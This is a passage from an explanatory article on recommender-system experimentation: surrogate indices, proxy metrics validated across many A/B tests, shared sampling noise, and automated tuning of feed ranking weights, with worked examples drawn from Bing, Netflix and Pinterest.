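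Such signals often reduce engagement at first. The 2024 review describes a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms from a random group's ranking. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group. Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run one to two weeks, so either company could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

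Two cases don't show how common such reversals are, and companies have more reason to publicise a sacrifice that worked than one that didn't. In 2024, the review found no clear public evidence that using surveys about individual items improves retention. The newer tests at Meta and Kuaishou provide some evidence, but the published effects are tiny and were measured over at most two weeks.

### What people say and what they do

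A platform has to decide which evidence to trust when people watch videos they say weren't worth watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to that of a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self reaches for the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The averages are

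items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit isn't negative. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
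| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| A little harder again | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both ways of reaching 14 items look identical in an A/B test of session length, although one raises the user's benefit to 7 and the other lowers it to 1. If a platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, engagement grows until the user suddenly quits. A moderate amount of content that appeals to impulse can still leave people better off if it is also more enjoyable on reflection.

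A survey that asks whether a video was worth the person's time could distinguish the two feeds. In the harder-to-stop feed, 4 of the 14 items come after the person has had enough, so about 29% of randomly chosen views would no longer be worth their time. Asking whether the video matches their interests might miss this, because someone who has had enough football clips may still be interested in football.

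Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is the main argument for giving surveys authority, because people can regret what they chose, and a platform that learns only from choices will keep serving what they regret. But reflection can also mislead. Someone may give a documentary five stars because they would like to be a person who watches documentaries, and then never finish one. An evening of silly videos may be what a tired person needs, even if they feel slightly guilty when asked about it. Choices also take more of people's time than survey answers do, and everyone who uses the app makes them.

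Returning to the app is a better guide to benefit than staying in it, because in the model only the reflective self decides to return. But a user is just as likely to return for a benefit of 1 as for a benefit of 5. Retention can therefore stay high while most of the benefit disappears, and a survey may be the only way to detect the loss early.

### People whom viewers' answers leave out

Surveys of viewers don't cover harm to anyone else. If a video humiliates a schoolboy, the classmates who watch it may well answer that it was worth their time. Asking them whether the post is good for the world invites them to consider him, but he still isn't surveyed.

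Averages can also hide harm to a few viewers. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos are harmless to most people but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and there may be too few survey answers from such viewers to affect a model's predictions. YouTube therefore looked at how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed 5% of users watched, instead of the average, for one change to its recommender.

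## Estimating long-run value from past experiments

A platform can also judge its short-run signals by what users do later, without asking them anything. It has records of who stayed and who left, and often the results of thousands of A/B tests. It needs some such check because figures from the first weeks of a test can move in the opposite direction from long-run value. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

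People searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now better relative to the ordinary results. The bug looked like progress because Bing's executives had made its share of all queries and revenue per search two of their main long-run goals. These short-run figures weren't reliable guides, since following them would have meant making Bing's results worse on purpose.

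Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries depend on queries per session and sessions per user. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall could mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments, because satisfied people come back. Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. A bug raises queries per session to 2.5, and in the first month sessions fall only to 9.5, so queries per user rise from 20 to 23.75. If sessions later fall to 7, queries per user drop to 17.5, and Bing is worse off even by its original measure, the number of queries.

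Sessions per user is a better guide but harder to measure. At Bing, running a test for longer hardly reduced the uncertainty in this metric, because the differences between users kept growing. The team needed more users instead. Many companies have this problem with their north star metrics, the slow outcomes they treat as their main goals, such as retention.

### The surrogate index

Analysts can judge an experiment before its long-run outcome is known by using a surrogate index, which is a prediction of that outcome from several short-run measurements. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and its assumptions.

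The method needs two sets of data. Historical records show what users did in their first weeks and whether they were still active months later. The experiment data show which version each user saw and what they did in the first weeks, but not yet the long-run outcome. Analysts use the historical records to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measures. They then apply the model to every user in the experiment and compare the average predictions for the users who saw each version.

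Let S be the short-run measures, X what the platform knew about the user beforehand, and Y the long-run outcome. The index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average long-run outcome, in the records, of users with short-run measures s and background x. If the model is linear, the calculation is a weighted sum:

predicted long-run effect = Σⱼ βⱼ × (effect on measure j)

where βⱼ is the regression coefficient of measure j. Suppose that in a video app's records, each extra visit in the first two weeks goes with a 2-point higher chance of still being active after six months, and each extra hour watched with a 0.5-point higher chance. A new ranking adds 0.05 visits per user and removes 0.1 hours. The predicted effect is 2 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05 points, so the new ranking looks slightly better. Nobody had to decide how many hours a visit is worth.

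### What the prediction assumes

Users must get the two versions at random, or effectively at random once the analysts adjust for X. An ordinary A/B test meets this condition, but the method also needs two assumptions that randomisation can't guarantee. W is the version a user saw, and P is whether the user belongs to the experiment or to the records. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar | means "among users with the same".

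Surrogacy (in the experiment): W ⊥ Y | S, X

Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X

Surrogacy requires that, among users with the same background and the same short-run behaviour, those who saw the new version are just as likely to stay as those who saw the old one. Any effect of the change on retention must therefore show up in the short-run measures. Comparability requires that the same short-run behaviour predict the same chance of staying in the experiment as in the records. It could fail if the records date from before a strong competitor appeared. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studies price discounts, where surrogacy means that a discount may affect long-term retention and revenue only through measured short-run outcomes, such as what customers consume and spend.

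Surrogacy fails when part of a change's effect on the long-run outcome bypasses the measures in the index. Suppose the video app starts playing the next video automatically. Watching rises by 0.4 hours, so the fitted model predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. But autoplay also irritates some people, who watch as much as before and then leave in the spring. Their leaving lowers the long-run figure by 0.5 points, so the true effect is −0.3 points rather than the predicted +0.2. More of the same data won't fix this, but adding a measure of the irritation, such as how many people turn autoplay off, might.

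Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index built on clicks alone predicts purchases that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index probably reduces the error.

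Surrogacy can fail even if none of a change's effect on the long-run outcome bypasses the short-run measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points to hidden causes that affect both short-run and long-run behaviour. Suppose watching has no effect on whether people stay, but people with a lot of free time watch 10 hours a week and 90% of them stay, while busy people watch 2 hours and 50% stay. In the records, retention will be 5 percentage points higher for each extra hour watched, so a change that gets everyone to watch one more hour has a predicted effect of 5 points and a true effect of zero. If the change also annoyed people a little, engagement would rise while retention fell, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with hidden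 causes like these.

Athey and colleagues prove that when no dataset contains both the version and the long-run outcome, researchers can't use the data to check whether the assumptions hold. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California for which they had complete data. They set aside the long-run outcomes at one site, Riverside, and predicted the programme's effect there using records from three other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimate of the effect on employment over nine years was close to the measured effect, and its standard errors were 35% smaller.

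The index is more precise because it leaves out the variation in the long-run outcome that the short-run measures can't predict. That precision can give false confidence, since the margin of error accounts for chance but not for the assumptions being wrong. The index's success in job training is also not evidence that it works for feeds. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices, each checked against long-run results from several studies of the same kind.

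There is some evidence against both assumptions for online products. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, report that data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash violate them. They note that many changes stay in place and so keep affecting users after the short-run measurements end.

### Comparing effects across experiments

A company with many long experiments can compare effects instead of users. For each past experiment, analysts plot the effect on the north star metric, such as retention, against the effect on a short-run measure, such as visits. If changes that raised visits more also raised retention more, the slope of a line fitted to the points estimates how much a visit is worth. Differences in users' free time can't distort this slope as they can distort a comparison between users, because random assignment gives both groups in each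 experiment about the same average free time.

Hartog and colleagues use this approach to predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days. Their method finds past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path and fits a regression to them. It needs only the average effect for each day, not data on individual users. However, it requires many past experiments, because each one counts as a single observation.

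Some changes will still affect retention in ways that don't run through the short-run measures. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Netflix, shows that the slope can still be right if these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the measures. The slope then gives the part of a change's effect on retention that runs through the measures. The condition fails if, for example, the changes that raise clicks most are also the most annoying.

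### Shared sampling error

Analysts never see the true effects, only estimates from a limited number of users. Suppose random assignment happens to put slightly more enthusiastic users in the group that sees the new version. Clicks and retention will both look better in that group, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, such accidents create a relationship of their own:

observed covariance = true covariance + sampling covariance

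Suppose changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention, because many of them promote clickbait, and the true covariance between the two effects is −0.2. Enthusiastic users click more and stay longer, which adds a sampling covariance of +0.5. The analysts observe −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3 and wrongly conclude that raising clicks improves retention.

More experiments of the same size would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Adding users to each experiment does help, because the sampling covariance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users.

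| Size of each experiment | True covariance | Sampling covariance | Observed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2.5 times as many users | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 10 times as many users | −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

Few platforms can make every experiment ten times as large, so analysts correct the estimate instead. The most direct way is to measure how clicks and retention vary together among users within each group, use that to estimate the sampling covariance, and subtract it. Another is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on retention in the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance. Bibaut and colleagues extend this with a jackknife, which pairs each user's outcomes with the effect estimated from everyone else in the experiment. They also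 study an estimator that fits the line while allowing for errors in both measures, but it generally gives a different slope if some experiments affect retention in ways that don't involve clicks.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list further options in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. For example, analysts can use only the experiments with the strongest effects, although they then learn from unusual changes. To see how large the noise problem is, they can randomly shuffle users between the two groups and repeat the analysis. Shuffling removes any true effects, so any relationship that still appears comes from noise.

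### When the noise helps

If the aim is only to rank possible proxies, removing the shared noise can make the ranking worse. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidate proxies.

| Covariance with the north star metric | Proxy A | Proxy B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sampling | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Proxy A is better, and it ranks first on average with or without the correction. But with a limited number of experiments, the observed covariances are uncertain, and subtracting the sampling part shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing that uncertainty. If the gap has a standard error of 0.4 in both cases, the uncorrected comparison ranks A first about 98% of the time and the corrected one only 69%. The corrected comparison would need sixteen times as many experiments to reach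 98%.

The example works only because the better proxy also has the larger sampling covariance. Provenzano looked for this pattern in 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando. Splitting each experiment's users into halves made it possible to measure each proxy's agreement with the north star without shared noise. Ranking the proxies by this measure and by shared noise gave two rankings with a correlation of 0.65.

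In simulations based on the same data, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs correctly. A method that removed all the shared noise and rescaled the result ordered 64% correctly. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy, did best, at 85%. On real experiments that Provenzano had held back, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulations, but no individual difference was statistically significant.

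Only about 10% of the variation in the measured effects on Zalando's north star metric was real, and the rest was noise. With a more reliable metric or many more experiments, correcting for shared noise can help. It also helps if the proxies with the most shared noise are the bad ones, as in the clickbait example. Suppose return visits have a true covariance of +0.1 with retention and a sampling covariance of +0.1. Their measured covariance is then 0.2, compared with 0.3 for clicks. Without a correction, clicks look like the better proxy, even though the changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention.

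Provenzano's result also doesn't help a team set weights. Proxies can be ranked correctly even when all the estimates are too high, but the team needs each weight to have the right sign and roughly the right size, so it still has to deal with the shared noise.

### Early decisions at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how well early predictions would have guided Netflix's launch decisions. They took 1,098 test versions from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms and used data from the first 14 days to predict each version's effect over 63 days. Their surrogate index made these predictions using only early daily values of the long-run metric. They assumed that a team launches a version if its effect is positive and statistically significant, then compared the decisions based on the 14-day predictions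 with those based on the 63-day results.

The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also passed at two months (precision). Of the versions that passed at two months, 65% would have been launched based on the index (recall). These three figures imply roughly the following counts.

| | Index would launch | Index would not launch |
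|---|---|---|
| Passed at two months | 68 | 37 |
| Did not pass | 18 | 975 |

Only about 10% of the versions passed at two months, so never launching anything would have given about 90% agreement. The 95% agreement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and precision and recall are better guides. Reassuringly, following the index would never have meant launching a version that was significantly harmful at two months.

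Missing a third of the good versions may still be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the loss by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many tests. This assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones.

The test was easier than it might appear because the outcome was an average over all 63 days, and the first 14 days made up 22% of what the index had to predict. People can also take much longer than two months to tire of a service. The results are good evidence that two weeks of data can often predict the two-month effects of changes to Netflix's recommendations, but not that they can predict the effects over a year.

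Netflix has also used past tests to choose between proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates how much the north star metric would have gained across 123 tests under each of several launch rules. The results led the company to adopt a new proxy, which it had computed for 257 tests by the time of writing. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes a framework from Google that uses a company's past tests to combine several proxies into one.

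Scoring decisions this way can overstate their payoff if analysts use data from the same users to choose a version and to measure its payoff, because a group that does well by chance inflates both results. In Provenzano's data, this mistake raised the apparent reward of the uncorrected method from 0.249 to 0.562.

### Blending a proxy with the north star

Sometimes a test measures both the proxy and the north star metric, and they disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the two that depends on the size of the test. In a small test, the estimate for the north star is mostly noise, so the proxy gets most of the weight. In an extremely large one, the team can ignore the proxy. The best weights are approximately proportional to

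(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects across experiments, and Γ contains the covariances of those effects with the true effects on the north star. Ω is the covariance matrix of individual users' outcomes, n is the number of users in each group, and z is how many standard errors above zero a result must be for the team to launch. The next table applies the formula to Chou's main simulation settings, in which true effects on the proxy vary ten times as much as true effects on the north star, and the two have a correlation of 0.8.

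| Users in each group | Weight on the proxy | Weight on the north star |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 98% |

Because effects on the proxy vary so much more, even a small weight gives it considerable influence. The two metrics have equal influence, measured as weight times the spread of true effects, at about 25,000 users per group. Chou's simulations suggest that blending the metrics can do substantially better than using either alone. The method also implies that a company should run many small tests if its proxy is excellent, and fewer, larger ones if its proxy is poor.

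### Where early results mislead

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that a long-run effect usually has the same sign as the short-run effect. Kohavi and colleagues had found no experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction. This pattern concerns the same metric measured early and late, so it is compatible with the Bing bug, which raised queries but put future visits at risk. The pattern also helps explain why the early effect on the north star metric itself is often hard to beat as a predictor.

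Reversals are more common for changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing tests. The exception for quality is a problem for feeds, because their weights determine how much quality counts against engagement. The Facebook and YouTube experiments in which engagement later reversed direction both involved quality terms. In another test, Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its results worse in a later experiment, people first put more effort into their searches and then gradually came back less often.

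An early effect can also have the right sign but the wrong size. A Pinterest test of badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can instead grow, taking around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that final size exponentially, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

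The experts' agreement is some evidence, because they see many tests that companies never publish. But companies run few long tests and tend to stop bad changes early, so even insiders have had little chance to see their long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues themselves describe systematic evidence as scarce.

Companies can audit a proxy by keeping a random holdout group on the old version for months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a surrogate index can't be validated without some long experiments. The music service Pandora varied the amount of advertising for 21 months, which gave researchers a benchmark for methods based on ordinary records. Their estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

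A few long experiments can expose a bad index, but estimating one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. Holdouts also take a lot of work to maintain and can be hard to interpret. If engineers keep improving the new version during the test, the result reflects a series of changes.

### Proxies that fail for some users

A proxy can work on average and still mislead about particular groups of users. For example, longer watch time might be a sign in new users that they will stay, but in heavy users that they are getting tired of the app. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a reliability score that accounts for this. The score gives 60% of its weight to the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the long-run outcome, 20% to how often the two effects have the same sign, and 20% to how rarely the proxy points the wrong way within a group of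 users.

The best proxies had the wrong sign in 13% of the group comparisons in advertising data and 68% of those in data from a short-video app. These figures call for caution because Amudala compares each group's proxy with the long-run effect on all users, not on that group. A proxy that correctly showed harm to heavy users would therefore count as a failure if the change helped users overall. The video data also cover only 7,176 users, so chance could account for many of the wrong signs.

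The experiments were simulated from public data, and in both datasets the score picked the same proxy as correlation alone. Amudala created the 50 advertising experiments by splitting one large trial at random, so the true effect is the same in all of them and the correlation across them reflects shared sampling error. Launch decisions based on the best proxies were right 98% of the time on average, but launching everything would have been right just as often. This test therefore provides almost no evidence that the score improves decisions, though checking proxies separately for different groups is still sensible.

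### From a coefficient to a weight

The coefficients in a surrogate index look much like ranking weights, and some algorithms use estimates of this kind to rank items. But a coefficient that is right for judging small changes may not be safe to use as a weight in an objective that the system maximises. Bibaut and colleagues prove that when the past changes were small, the coefficient approximates an average slope, the rate at which the north star metric changed close to the product's state at the time. The slope may be quite different far from that state.

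Suppose a feed shows ten posts, x of which are short videos, and its long-run value is 4x − 0.5x². It now shows two short videos. In tests that add 0.1 short videos on average, long-run value rises by nearly 0.2, so the coefficient is about 2 per short video.

| Short videos in the feed | Value predicted from the coefficient | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 |
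| 10 | 22 | −10 |

A team can rely on the coefficient to decide whether to show slightly more short videos, but a ranker that maximises the value it predicts will fill all ten places with short videos.

Small launches can lead to the same feed more slowly. Going from two short videos to ten would take 80 launches that each add 0.1 videos. The first 20 would help and the other 60 would do harm, but all 80 would look good to a team that kept using the original coefficient. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so a team that doesn't update its estimates could reach ten videos quickly.

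The relationship between a proxy and the long-run outcome can also break because people find new ways to raise the proxy. One workshop participant described a team that learns from past tests that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. A ranker that maximises clicks can favour clickbait and so break the relationship without anyone intending it.

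Some coefficients also depend on how noisy a test is. In the blending example, the proxy's weight falls from 93% to 2% as the test gets larger, even though the proxy's relationship to the north star hasn't changed. This makes sense for interpreting a test, but it is no reason to change how much a click counts in someone's feed. It is safer to move the ranking weights slightly in the direction the coefficients indicate, run a long test, and then re-estimate the coefficients.

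### Retention is also a proxy

Even a perfect surrogate index predicts only the outcome that analysts fitted it to. That outcome is often retention, which is itself a proxy for users' welfare. Kohavi and colleagues assume that satisfied people come back. This is plausible for a search engine, because people usually arrive with a task and can try a competitor if the results are bad, but less so for a feed that people open out of habit.

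In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention can stay high while most of the benefit to users disappears. Notifications that make people anxious about missing something could raise retention for years, so a high score for them on an index of predicted retention would be accurate. Longer experiments and better statistics would not reveal the lost benefit to users, though surveys might.

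## Learning the weights automatically

A team that adjusts the weights slightly, runs a long test and re-estimates their effects could automate most of that cycle. The simplest systems look for one set of weights that works well for everyone. Others choose new weights for each request, and the most automated ones produce a score without explicit weights.

### Searching with A/B tests

Bayesian optimisation treats the feed as a black box. Engineers try a few sets of weights in A/B tests and record one result for each, such as the change in the number of visits. Software then fits a statistical model that predicts the result for untried weights and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software uses these predictions to pick the next weights to test, updates the model with the result and repeats.

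Suppose an app has tested several reply weights up to 6, and the model makes these predictions about visits.

| Reply weight | Predicted change | Standard error | Prediction plus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.10% | 0.02 | +0.14% |
| 6 | +0.11% | 0.03 | +0.17% |
| 9 | +0.05% | 0.12 | +0.29% |

A common rule is to test the option with the highest value in the last column. Here that is 9, even though the model predicts that 6 will do better, because the app has so little data on weights that high. If 9 does badly, the model will also lower its predictions for 8 and 10, and the search will move back towards 6.

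The number of tests needed depends mainly on the number of weights. The simplest curved surface with a peak is a quadratic. With d weights, it has (d + 1)(d + 2) / 2 unknown coefficients: one constant, a slope and a curvature for each weight, and an interaction for each pair of weights. That is 10 coefficients for three weights, 28 for six and 231 for twenty, and estimating them all takes at least as many tests. A search can stop sooner if it finds good weights early, or need more tests if the results are noisy.

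This takes a lot of users when the objective is retention. If each test needed 2.6 million users, as in the earlier example, tuning six weights would take 73 million users and tuning twenty would take 600 million. The model pools evidence from similar settings, so each test can be smaller, but the total number of users still grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. Running two-week tests one after another would take over a year for six weights, so teams run several at once. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) combines live tests with offline ones.

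Each test also gives some users worse weights than they would otherwise have had. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) simulates five rounds of tests that choose ranking weights for each user. The designers decide how much users in the tests matter compared with users who get the final weights, and can base this on the number of people in each group. If 5 million people take part in the tests and 95 million will get the final weights, riskier tests are easier to justify than if the groups are the same size.

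AI agents can also propose the weights. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), agents suggest settings for several stages of a recommender, including the weights, and live A/B tests compare them with the current settings. The agents choose what to try next instead of a statistical model, but the search still needs the tests.

### Predicting the rest of the visit

Better weights can't make up for signals that leave out what matters. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest added predictions of what people do later in a visit. Suppose someone opens a picture of a lamp, looks through related pictures (Pins, in Pinterest's terms) and saves some of them. The lamp gets credit for the later saves:

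downstream reward = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) × rᵢ

where rᵢ is the value of the user's i-th action after the recommendation, and γ is a discount of at most 1 that gives later actions less credit. If each save is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the user saves the first and third related Pins, the lamp earns 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A part of the ranking model, called a head, learns to predict this total, and the prediction gets a weight in the ranking sum like any other signal.

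To choose which later actions to reward, Wang and colleagues studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active, using it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. People who became active had often clicked on more Pins, but they had also seen more. When the team divided clicks by Pins seen and compared the result with each person's usual rate, a higher-than-usual rate was associated with a lower chance of becoming active. Saves and longer exploration of related Pins still predicted a higher chance.

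These are correlations. The team argues that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster returns, but someone planning a kitchen might do all three however Pinterest ranks the Pins. The live tests, which ran on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks, are therefore more important. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. The team also reports a 0.1% rise in weekly users from the deeper-session rewards.

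Pinterest sets the weights outside the ranking model with a search tool called HyperOPT. Wang and colleagues say this makes it easier to add new predictions and enforce product constraints than training a model to learn the weights along with everything else. They look for weights that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement about the same.

Another head shows how a search can go wrong when a signal is badly defined. It predicts whether someone will open a Pin and leave almost at once, and its weight is negative. The first version counted any visit to a Pin that lasted under a second and was followed by no useful action. Home-feed metrics improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement fell among less committed users, whom Pinterest calls non-core. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app.

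The team found that half a second was a better dividing line for non-core users. They changed the definition, retuned the weight and ran the test for a month. Successful sessions rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, people hid and reported fewer Pins, and the numbers of active users improved for both groups. A search for the weight with the best average result would not have revealed the problem, because the average was already improving.

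### Learning from randomised weights

Jeunen and colleagues learn more from each user by giving people slightly different weights, drawn at random around the current ones. They treat the whole set of weights as an action, the outcome for the user as its reward, and a rule for choosing the weights, possibly at random, as a policy. They can then use the logs from one policy to estimate how well many others would have done.

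The estimator gives more influence to users whose weights the new policy would have been likely to choose:

estimated reward = Σᵢ ρᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ, with ρᵢ = π(aᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the set of weights that user i got and rᵢ is the outcome. The old policy had a probability π₀(aᵢ) of drawing those weights, and the new one would have a probability π(aᵢ). (Weights can take any value, so these are really probability densities.)

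For example, suppose an app draws a reply weight of 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The new policy would use 5 half the time and 6 the other half, so ρ is 0 for a weight of 4, 1 for 5 and 2 for 6. By chance, 25 users get a weight of 4, 45 get 5 and 30 get 6, and 80% of each group return. Dividing the weighted returns by the number of users gives (45 × 0.8 + 2 × 30 × 0.8) / 100 = 84%, which is too high because 30 users got a 6 instead of the expected 25. Dividing by the sum of the ratios, 105, gives the correct 80%.

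The best policy is usually a single set of weights, and no user will have received exactly that set. Jeunen and colleagues therefore count users whose weights were close to the best set, giving more weight to closer users. If "close" is defined very narrowly, the estimate depends on a handful of people, and if it is defined very widely, it includes people whose feeds were quite different.

The software could easily pick weights that only look good because a few of the users near them happened to return. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. To guard against it, the method maximises the lower end of a confidence interval:

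estimated reward − 1.96 × standard error

Suppose a small change has an estimated gain of 0.3% with a margin of error of 0.1 points, and a large change has an estimated gain of 0.8% with a margin of 0.9 points. The lower ends are +0.2% and −0.1%, so the method selects the small change. It avoids uncertain weights because it is used to decide what to launch. Bayesian optimisation also takes uncertainty into account, but it favours uncertain weights because it is used to decide what to test.

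Standard intervals are too narrow when a few users dominate the estimate, so Jeunen and colleagues widen them based on the largest share of the weighted reward that comes from any one user. By their formula, the margin roughly doubles if one user accounts for half of the reward, and grows by about 5% if the largest share is 5%. In simulations, this correction reduced the number of users needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

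They also advise against drawing each weight uniformly from a range. A single weight falls in the inner 80% of its range 80% of the time, but eight weights all do so only about one time in six (0.8⁸), so most users get at least one fairly extreme weight. A bell curve produces more draws near the current weights, where most realistic changes are.

The real data came from a three-week experiment that randomised the weights for 4.5 million users on a short-video platform. The model predicted nine signals. The existing weights were hard to beat, since staff had chosen them for their correlation with retention and then tuned them in several rounds of live tests.

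Retention was too noisy to learn from. The intervals for the new weights included gains of up to 300%, which no change of ranking could produce. Jeunen and colleagues instead maximised a more sensitive metric, learned from past A/B tests to detect improvements in the north star. They then ran two 14-day live tests, and the table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in each outcome.

| Outcome | Platform A, 6.4 million users, one set of weights | Platform B, 10 million users, separate weights for each feed |
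|---|---|---|
| Learned metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Using the app the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Users with many positive interactions | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

On both platforms, the method improved the metric it maximised, which is good evidence that the estimates from the logs were useful. Retention improved detectably only on platform B. Separate weights for each feed may have helped there, but the platforms differ in too many other ways to tell. Even a metric that was a good guide to past changes can rise without the north star improving, as the result on platform A illustrates.

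### Different weights for each request

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose a series of actions that leads to the largest total reward. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), from the Chinese company Tencent, uses it to set the weights. At each request, the system uses the user's current state to pick a weight for each prediction. The user's reactions provide the reward, and the system learns from logs which weights lead to the highest total reward over a session.

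Suppose one set of weights produces a long video worth 10 to the user, who then leaves. Another produces a video worth 8, after which the user stays to watch another worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9 per request, the second choice is worth 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 13.4. A system that considered only the current request would choose the first, because 10 is more than 8.

*UnifiedRL* (2024) argues that older searches are inefficient and ignore differences between users by giving everyone the same weights. *SaFRO* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to short-video search, adds that they mostly focus on immediate feedback. But Bayesian optimisation can also maximise a long-term metric, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out, though each round takes as long as the metric takes to measure. Reinforcement learning gets answers faster partly by optimising over a shorter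 period. UnifiedRL, for example, adds up rewards within a session, which may last only a few minutes.

Pinterest provides the best evidence that varying the weights matters. Zhou and colleagues compared their system, which chooses weights for each request, with a version that used that system's average weights for every request. For example, the standard weight on views of related Pins was 9.1, but the learned system used 11.83 on average, so the fixed version used 11.83.

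| Change from the existing ranking | Saves | Related-Pin metric | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights at the learned averages | −0.24% | +0.07% | +0.02% |
| Weights chosen for each request | +0.12% | +0.21% | +0.11% |

The learned system seems to gain by using the right weights at the right time, although the differences are small. If it had only found better average weights, the two rows would be similar.

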